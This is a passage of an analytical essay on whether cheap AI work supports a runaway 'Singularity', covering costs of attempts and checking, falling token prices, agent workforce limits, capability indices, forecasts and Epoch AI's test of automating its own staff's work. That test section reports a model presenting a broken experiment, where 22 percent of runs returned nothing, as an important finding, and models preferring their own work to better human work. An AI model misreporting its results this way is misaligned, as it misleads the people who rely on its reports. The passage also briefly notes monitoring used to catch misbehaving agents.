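AI research also tolerates many kinds of failure. Most failed experiments only waste compute, whereas a single wrong move in the Towers of Hanoi ruins the solution. A research system can let nine out of ten agents fail if it can tell that the tenth succeeded. It can also test a change on a small model first, keep old versions and undo a bad decision. The dangerous faults are the much smaller number that pass every check and enter the next model. A high success rate on ordinary tasks is little evidence that a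 system will avoid them.

One advantage of shared faults is that a correction to one copy can go to all of them, whereas each human employee has to learn the lesson separately. Developers can reduce the risk of shared blind spots by having a different model check the work, preferably one trained on different data. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and many developers train on similar text and reward success on similar tasks. Exact tests, such as proof checkers, avoid this problem where they are available.

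Altman's proposed robots, which would build other robots and data centres, would supply the labour for hardware repairs, though the robots would need repair too. There is no comparable engineering fix for wrong goals. Extra copies, retries and checkpoints make a system better at reaching the goal it already has, so the correction has to come from a source with independent and accurate information about what people wanted.

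## What more AI work costs

Retries, votes and checks can make an unreliable AI system dependable, but each of them adds to the cost of a result. In the Singularity story, that cost stays close to zero however much work the systems do. The story merges five costs that behave very differently:

- copying a trained model;
- running the copy;
- getting a task done, which includes paying for failed attempts;
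- checking the result;
- developing the next model.

Copying an AI model is almost free. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A fast link inside a data centre can copy it in a couple of minutes, and storing it costs roughly $20 a month. But the copy does no work until somebody loads it onto chips.

### Free copies and free work

The idea that more output might cost nothing comes from the economics of information goods, such as books, films and software. In *Information Rules* (1998), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained that these goods cost a lot to create and very little to copy. Competition tends to push prices towards marginal cost, so sellers need copyright or other protection to earn back the cost of the first copy. Jeremy Rifkin extended the argument to physical goods in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). He expected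 renewable energy, 3D printing and networks of cheap sensors to bring the marginal cost of many goods close to zero once people had paid for the equipment.

A trained model is an information good, but the work it does is not, because a running model occupies chips that cannot serve another user at the same time. Playing a song, by contrast, does not stop anyone else from playing it. Rifkin's condition about equipment also matters more for AI than for songs, because AI equipment is expensive and goes out of date within a few years.

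Altman makes a more careful claim, that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He expects this to happen as data centre production becomes automated. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

Electricity is a small part of what computing costs today. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year if it lasts five years. Running it at full power uses about $0.9 billion worth of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If robots built the data centre and its chips for nothing, computing would cost about a tenth of what it does now. That saving could happen only once, and any further fall would have to come from cheaper electricity, more efficient chips or better algorithms.

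Altman also writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". The phrase goes back to 1954, when Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but the power stations were expensive, and household electricity is still metered.

### The cost of an accepted result

What a buyer wants is a result good enough to use. If each attempt has the same chance of success, and someone checks every attempt, then on average

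cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Suppose an agent's attempt costs $2 and half of its attempts succeed. An engineer paid $120 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, which costs $10. An accepted result then costs ($2 + $10)/0.5 = $24. If the price of an attempt falls by 90 percent, to $0.20, an accepted result still costs $20.40.

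| Check and chance of success | Attempt costs $2 | Attempt costs $0.20 | Attempt is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 check, 50 percent succeed | $24.00 | $20.40 | $20.00 |
| $10 check, 95 percent succeed | $12.63 | $10.74 | $10.53 |
| 5-cent check, 50 percent succeed | $4.10 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Free check, 50 percent succeed | $4.00 | $0.40 | $0 |

If checking is free, a tenfold fall in the price of an attempt makes each result ten times cheaper. The near-zero claim therefore holds for work that a program can check for almost nothing, such as making code run faster while it still passes its tests. It does not hold if a person has to read every result. If the buyer skipped the check, each result would cost only $2, but half would be wrong and nobody would know which.

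When checks are expensive, reliability matters more than price. Including checks, an accepted result costs $12.63 from an agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 95 percent of the time, but $20.40 from one that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds half the time.

AI systems can do some of the checking, and the cost of those checks falls along with the cost of the work. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much inference compute as the work being monitored, though this varied a lot with the type of work. At that rate, a $2 attempt would cost 40 cents to monitor. But this monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving agents, and research results still need to be checked separately for correctness.

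People also spend time on a task before there is a result to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that someone had intervened at least once in more than half of agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The cost of an attempt includes this labor, which does not get cheaper when chip prices fall.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. But repeated runs of an agent on the same task tend to end the same way, so retries often waste money. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others. At $12 for each attempt and check, trying 100 tasks once costs $1,200 and produces 50 results, or $24 each. Retrying the 50 failed tasks costs another $600 and produces nothing, which raises the cost per result to $36.

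Long tasks are expensive because the chance of success falls with length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 12 hours, each attempt costs $4 per hour a person would need, and checking is free. Suppose also that a person costs $120 an hour and always succeeds.

| Length of task | Agent's chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50 percent | $96 | $1,440 |
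| 24 hours | 25 percent | $384 | $2,880 |
| 48 hours | 6 percent | $3,072 | $5,760 |
| 72 hours | 1.6 percent | $18,432 | $8,640 |

The agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about 59 hours. Making its attempts ten times cheaper would raise that limit to about 99 hours, but doubling its half-life would raise it to 118. The half-life model probably underestimates how often agents finish very long tasks, and a team can often split a task and check each part. Even so, lower prices alone do little to make very long tasks affordable if agents rarely finish them.

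### How fast prices fall

AI companies usually charge outside customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) collected their list prices and found that the median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million in June 2020, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents in February 2025, or 1/600 as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better on most benchmarks than GPT-4, which had cost $30. But some models still cost far more, and prices in the dataset ranged from 1 cent to $150.

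The price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer, since models differ in how good they are and how many tokens they use. A better measure is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who tracked this cost on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast. At this rate, a $2 attempt would cost 15 cents after a year and about a cent after two, while an engineer's check would still cost $10.

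The cost has fallen because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, find ways to run any given model with less computing, and train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same share. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

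Better chips explain a minor part of the fall in price. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Even if buyers got the full benefit, a 13-fold fall in price over a year would still require a nearly ninefold fall from other sources, mostly software.

Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. In February 2026 Epoch AI put it very roughly at five- to tenfold a year, while the group's earlier range, given in the profile *Epoch AI*, ran from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the level of performance. All these estimates rely on benchmarks, where small models that imitate large ones tend to do unusually well. Such models seem more brittle in other work. There may also be a minimum size for a good general agent, however well its developers train it, and the price would fall more slowly as models approached that size.

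The prices buyers pay have fallen much more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported data on American businesses from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. These businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September, a fall of 41 percent. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price of fixed performance would have fallen by about 72 percent over the same six months. The difference is partly because many customers buy better models as they appear, though the leading models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September.

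### More computing per task

The price of a given level of performance is falling, but the best systems have been using more computing per task. Reasoning models and agents need many more tokens than a model that answers immediately. Between GPT-2 and the leading models of late 2025, the number of parameters grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens used per task about 100,000-fold, according to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*.

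Ord asked whether the best agents were becoming cheaper or more expensive than people. He divided the cost of a task at an agent's 50 percent time horizon by the length of that horizon, which gives a kind of hourly wage. He took the costs from a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grew with its budget. As spending rose, the agents improved quickly at first, then hardly at all.

At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Human engineers cost $120 an hour. The agents cost much more near the limit of their abilities, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

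Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and inferred that METR's trend came partly from unsustainable growth in spending. But he compared only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older, expensive model. Ord thought the true costs of the OpenAI models might be several times lower.

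The method probably overstates the cost of a typical task as well. The budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any task, so it has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks that the agent solves. Dividing it by the length of a medium-length task gives too high an hourly rate. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of only $1.29. Across successive leading models, successful runs on tasks near the 50 percent horizon cost about 3 percent of what a person would cost, with no upward trend. The 3 percent may be an underestimate, because agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but including failed runs still shows no upward trend.

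Spending per task has grown partly because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in cost relative to human work. Suppose one model completes a one-hour task for $4, and its successor completes a ten-hour task for $40. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but each task still costs a thirtieth of what a $120-an-hour engineer would cost. If the successor needed $600 for the ten-hour task, it would cost half as much as the engineer, and its relative cost could not rise much further before the engineer became cheaper. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks, without a rise in relative cost. The exceptions include some of the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used far more computing relative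 to human cost.

A task that is expensive when an AI first completes it may not stay expensive. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the models in his comparison were all new and leading when METR tested them, so the comparison could not show how quickly an ability becomes cheaper after it first appears. If a difficult task costs $50,000 when an AI first completes it, and costs fall tenfold a year, it will cost $500 two years later. That delay matters for a runaway process because the newest model is supposed to do the research, and its abilities have had the least time to become cheaper.

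By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay, and by early September a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The average must therefore have been at least $940 a day, since the top tenth of researchers add at least $700 to it and the next 40 percent at least $240. The research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If all these figures describe roughly the same period, eight hours of agent work cost at least $300, or about $38 an hour.

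That is a cost per hour of running, and an agent may do several hours' worth of human work in that time. The Rundown AI points out that the spending figures also don't show the value of what the agents produced. But $300 for an agent's working day is well above zero. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable only if AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. An AI that needed ten times the budget to do the same research would not meet that standard.

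### What a full data centre gives up

The marginal cost of an AI task depends on whether any chips are idle. Suppose a chip uses 15 cents' worth of electricity an hour, and customers would pay $3 an hour to use it. If the chip would otherwise be idle, an extra hour of work costs its owner 15 cents. If every chip is busy, the extra work displaces a paying customer, and the hour costs the owner the $3 that customer would have paid, which economists call an opportunity cost.

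So Altman's electricity price applies to a data centre with spare capacity, perhaps at night. In a shortage, the price rises to whatever the next user would pay. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More capable AI could widen the gap, because an hour on a chip is worth more if the model running on it does more valuable work.

An AI company faces the same choice when it uses its own model for research. When its chips are all in use, customer prices are therefore a reasonable estimate of the true cost of that use, even though the company pays nobody. OpenAI valued its own use at customer prices.

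An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 shows how readily a company can put its chips to other uses. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning, in which models train by attempting tasks, fell by 59 percent for models of Astra's class. Work on other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI concluded that when new controls come in, compute remains valuable and moves to other research.

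### How many AI workers the chips can run

A company with a fixed stock of chips can make as many copies of a model as it likes, but it can run only a limited number at once. Fast memory is one of the limits. A group of chips has to hold the model's parameters, which its agents can share, and a separate record of the work in progress for each agent. The number of agents that fit is

(total memory − memory for the parameters) / memory for each agent's record

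For example, a group of chips with 2,000 gigabytes of memory could hold 100 agents if the model filled 1,000 gigabytes and each agent needed another 10. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1.5 million of them would have 120 million gigabytes, enough for 60,000 such groups and 6 million agents.

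If half the chips did training and experiments instead, the rest could hold 3 million agents. If longer tasks also meant that each agent needed 20 gigabytes, the number would fall to 1.5 million. Working around the clock at human speed, these agents would be equivalent to 4.5 million people on eight-hour shifts. That would be far more researchers than any company has ever employed, but each agent would take up memory that another could have used.

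In October 2026, Epoch AI used memory supply, performance tests and the cost of an agent-hour to estimate how many AI agents could run worldwide at the same time. It estimated that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open models. In a newsletter on the same research, Epoch AI noted that AI agents could outnumber US workers and asked whether there would be enough work for the agents.

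Whether millions or billions of AI agents can run depends largely on a choice between quality and quantity. Smaller models allow more agents, but each is less capable. Longer reasoning involves the same tradeoff. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that if a model's performance depends on using more inference compute, each copy uses more of the supply and fewer copies can run at once. The first AI to match human researchers might therefore provide only a fairly small and expensive workforce. That would weaken the early feedback in the growth models, which assume a large number of AI workers as soon as automation begins.

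More efficient software can enlarge the AI workforce without new chips, an effect the growth model represents as L = H × A. The effect is weaker if each agent needs more computing as its tasks become harder. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if better models and inference compute are strong complements, slow growth in inference compute could reduce what better models contribute to research.

Crowding also limits how much a larger workforce adds. With λ at 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress only about four times as fast. In July 2026, the economist Phil Trammell argued in a report for Epoch AI that progress with millions of AI researchers might depend on how well they could divide a problem, coordinate their work and recombine the parts.

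### Cheaper work and larger bills

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. The engines made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it. Total spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves and people use 2.8 times as much, they spend 40 percent more.

AI seems to be following this pattern. Willison describes a chart that values the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use at customer prices. The value rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. In October, Epoch AI found that spending by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. The price of a given level of performance was falling fast at the same time, so the amount of work must have grown even faster than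 the spending.

Lower prices were probably not the main reason for the steepest rise, which came in late July and August. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model can increase spending by making more tasks worth attempting. It can also be worth a higher price. In the table of accepted results, the more reliable agent cost less per accepted result even at ten times the price per attempt.

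A company can spend more on AI even as the price per token falls, if it uses more tokens, so a rising bill does not show that AI work is becoming more expensive. Fortune reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who has an interest in larger bills, attributes them to exponential growth in both the complexity of models and their use by people and agents.

### The price of the next model

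The costs described so far are for using an existing model. Training a new one is a separate cost, which has grown 3.5-fold a year for leading models, according to Epoch AI. The compute used for training has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chips haven't become cheaper fast enough to offset that.

A company can spread the cost of developing a model over everything the model does. A billion dollars of development adds $1 to the cost of each task if the model does a billion tasks, but only one cent if it does 100 billion. A model that is expensive to develop can therefore be cheap to use. But the Singularity story requires a series of better models, and developing each new model costs far more than copying the old one.

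El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that rising development costs show there is no intelligence explosion. If AI were improving itself, each further improvement should take less effort. Instead, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, shrank from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that progress comes from people putting in ever more resources, and that this refutes Good's mechanism.

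The shrinking gains are weak evidence, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent. A model that scores 90 can gain at most ten more points, however much it improves. Suppose two series of models both start at 50 percent, with one right answer for every wrong one. In one series, the ratio of right to wrong answers doubles each year. In the other, it doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and so on, so the improvement accelerates.

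| Year | Score with steady improvement | Gain | Score with accelerating improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| 1 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 13.3 | 85.7 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 94.1 | 5.2 | 99.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 97.0 | 2.9 | 99.9 | 0.7 |

The accelerating series ends up with smaller gains than the steady one because its models reach the ceiling sooner. A fall in gains from 16.1 points to 3.6 is compatible with slowing, steady or accelerating progress.

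Total spending is also a poor measure of the effort needed for each improvement. Companies may spend more because they expect a better return. Over the years El Louadi covers, they also tried to improve many skills that MMLU does not test, such as programming and tool use.

The premise about falling effort is stronger than the evidence for it. In the example where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the AI workforce doubles each time, so the work takes three-quarters as long. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling therefore costs a quarter less than the last. Costs should fall in this way during an explosion driven by software alone, but only once AI does most of the research. By El Louadi's own account, people conceived every major advance of 2023–2025. Rising budgets in those years are good evidence that progress still depended on outside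 money, and they count against the view that a self-sustaining process had already begun, but they provide little evidence about what happens after automation.

A fairer test would measure the resources needed for equal steps on a scale without a ceiling while AI does a growing share of the work. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing to such a scale. Epoch AI reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute had been growing at a roughly steady rate since 2020, so each step up in training compute brought a larger gain. But reasoning models use much more computing for each answer, so some of the computing needed for progress moved from training the models to running them.

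## Capability as one number, and the forecasts built on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes a model's capabilities as one number, like the variable C in growth models. The Singularity story depends on that number measuring something real. If capability is a single rising quantity, a system that gets better at AI research also gets better at everything else. But progress in one kind of work may not carry over to another, and the shape of the rise depends on the scale people choose.

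### The same progress on different scales

Chess players have Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a game between two players, if we ignore draws. The rating comes from a more basic quantity, strength, which works in ratios: a player with three times the strength of another has odds of three to one. The rating is just the logarithm of strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

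Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points a year.

| Year | Gain in rating | Strength, relative to the start | Games won against the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 90.9 percent |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99.0 percent |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9 percent |

All three columns describe the same program, whose rating rises linearly and strength exponentially, while its share of games won has almost stopped rising. In the paper for Forethought, Ord notes that researchers sometimes contrast linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when the difference may come only from the use of ratings. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. A linear gain in chess rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

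The ECI works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. In outline, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On any one benchmark, each extra point of C multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A steady rise of 14 points a year is therefore exponential growth in the odds.

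Time horizons, by contrast, are on a scale like strength. At the November rate, they double every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year. If both trends held over the same period, each doubling would correspond to roughly four points on the index. The same models can therefore follow a straight line on a chart of the index and a steep exponential on a chart of time horizons.

The doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic is measured on a logarithmic scale, so if the earlier pace multiplied the odds of success by four each year, the later one multiplies them by 16. This is a stronger finding than an accelerating curve on a chart of time horizons, because steady progress on the index could produce such a curve. But it still depends on a point near the top of the index representing as much progress as a point lower down, and nobody has an independent way to check that.

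### Measures that reach infinity

Changing the scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it does not so easily remove a singularity. If a quantity grows without limit as a date approaches, so does its logarithm. In the first section's example, where each cycle takes half as long as the last, capability grows as 2/(2 − t) and becomes infinite after two years. Its base-10 logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, although it is only 6.3 a millionth of a year earlier.

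The exception is a measure with a ceiling. A system that does 90 percent of a set of tasks correctly and improves by two percentage points a month would reach 100 percent in five months. Engineers often report reliability instead as the average time, or number of tasks, between failures.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 percent | 10 |
| 1 | 92 percent | 12.5 |
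| 2 | 94 percent | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96 percent | 25 |
| 4 | 98 percent | 50 |
| 5 | 100 percent | Infinite |

The number of tasks per failure grows by 25 percent in the first month, 33 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third, and it becomes infinite in the fifth. This growth has all the features of a mathematical singularity, but the only change in month five is that the system stops making mistakes on those tasks.

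Ord compares this with the history of black hole physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, while the infinity at the black hole's centre did not.

METR's time horizon has the same property. An AI with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be unable to learn continually on the job, or need far more examples than a person to pick up a new skill. Another system could solve much harder problems with much less computing. Ord also doubts that such a measure could drive an explosion, because it tracks how long a system can keep working rather than how fast it works, so a longer horizon need not shorten the cycle time.

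Even algorithmic efficiency, the central quantity in the growth equation, could in principle become infinite without making an AI good at everything. Much recent progress came from training models on tasks whose answers a program can check. With unlimited computing power, a model might solve every such task and still be mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

### What the index and the time horizon leave out

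The ECI avoids the ceiling of a single benchmark, but it hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable led on the software version, 167 to 164, so which model was more capable depended on the work a buyer had in mind.

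A model's score can also change without any change to the model. By late October, the same two models had scores of 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A difference of two or three points between models is therefore no larger than an ordinary revision.

The time horizon has a unit anyone can understand, but its value depends on the tasks chosen. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Each changed somewhat, though the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. This is reassuring about the trend for software work, but it doesn't show whether a model that finishes a week-long programming task could also spend a week negotiating a contract or running a kitchen.

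A deeper disagreement is over what a capability score should measure. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On that view, a model that reaches 90 percent after practising on a million examples may be less intelligent than one that reaches 70 percent after ten. The ECI would rank them the other way round. Both rankings are useful, but one reflects current skill and the other reflects learning efficiency. The Singularity story often relies on both, because it assumes a machine that already has more skills and will also learn new ones faster.

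### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues model capability as two quantities instead of one. Narrow capability is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to do the work that raises economic output. In their model, the feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so it can speed up whether or not AI is good at law, sales or nursing.

As before, efficiency accelerates if the feedback effects add up to more than 1. Broad capability accelerates only if the sum stays above 1 after a further adjustment for any weakening of the link between efficiency and broad capability.

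Suppose the feedback effects add up to 1.2, which is enough to produce a singularity in efficiency. At first, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 1 percent, but this effect weakens by 0.3 percent with each further 1 percent gain in efficiency. The sum for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold for a singularity.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in broad capability |
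|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 18-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 27-fold |
| Unlimited | 28-fold |

In this example an intelligence explosion happens inside the AI companies, and everyone else sees a large but limited improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think the link could weaken if models overtook people at improving algorithms but lacked the data to do so in practical fields. This is plausible, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

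Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They find it plausible that an acceleration would cover most work that is easy to check, including much mathematics and programming. This would matter to the real economy, but the effects would be extremely uneven.

AI research includes work of both kinds. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of that method's gains. This is a single discovery, and a hard one to match, but the result suggests that an acceleration confined to narrow skills might stall for lack of good ideas. If AI gained the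 judgement to keep the acceleration going, some of that judgement would probably be useful outside AI research too.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which produces the capabilities index, tested whether models with high scores could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

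*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65 percent of the quality requirements. Epoch AI would hand over a task only at 100 percent. The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable produced a graphic too cluttered to communicate much, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

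*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, gives results for six newer models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two of Anthropic's models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly level on the index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

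Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had recently set an index record of 174. If the October and November tests are comparable, Astra gained about five index points between versions while its average on real work stayed the same. Fable gained eight points and did much better. A rise on the index is not enough to predict how much a model will improve at this kind of work.

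The test is small, and one organisation set both the tasks and the standard. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as human employees normally do. But Hong and colleagues have a persuasive explanation for why strong models have had limited economic effects: someone still has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. A task with ten requirements shows how much those mistakes matter. If the model meets each requirement independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

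| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65 percent | 1 percent |
| 82 percent | 14 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 98 percent | 82 percent |

These figures show that the number of tasks a company can hand over may stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, while the average score rises steadily. They are not predictions for Epoch AI's tasks, because real requirements differ in difficulty. Epoch AI had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

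### The case for wide spillover

Other evidence suggests that gains in mathematics and code do spread to other work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's, so models cannot succeed by satisfying an automatic check. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects when the benchmark came out. Fable 5 met it on 15.8 percent, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the gain came from better software around the models, and five projects in six still fell short. But the improvement is large, and an acceleration limited to mathematics and code should have had little effect on this kind of work.

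Games provide a weaker case. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. They could have learned a lot about the game from the internet, so Epoch AI also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 percent for top human players. Its skill evidently extended to a game it knew much less about, but games have clear rules and unmistakable results.

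Mathematics is the most striking example. Many people expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making discoveries. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to having expected one too. In September 2026 AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Skill at test questions thus carried over to original research. But proofs can settle arguments in mathematics, so these results are weaker evidence of skill at choosing a business strategy or designing a clear chart.

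Companies can also use faster research to improve whatever their models do badly. If AI makes new training methods cheap to try, companies can test some aimed at judgement, taste and learning from few examples. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that progress in easily checked work may eventually carry over to other work. How soon that happens depends on whether researchers can find a good training signal for work that no program can score.

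On balance, the evidence favours the view that capability gains spill over partially and after a delay. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet Epoch AI observed that AI's economic effects remained muted, so high scores should be interpreted with caution.

### What the forecasts are about

Disagreements over breadth help to explain why forecasts seem so far apart. Another reason is that they date different events.

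The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%.

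Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. His earlier work on returns to research found that the data were often too weak to test the growth models. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast published Erdil's estimates on November 27 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records of forecasting geopolitical questions.

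| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
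| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

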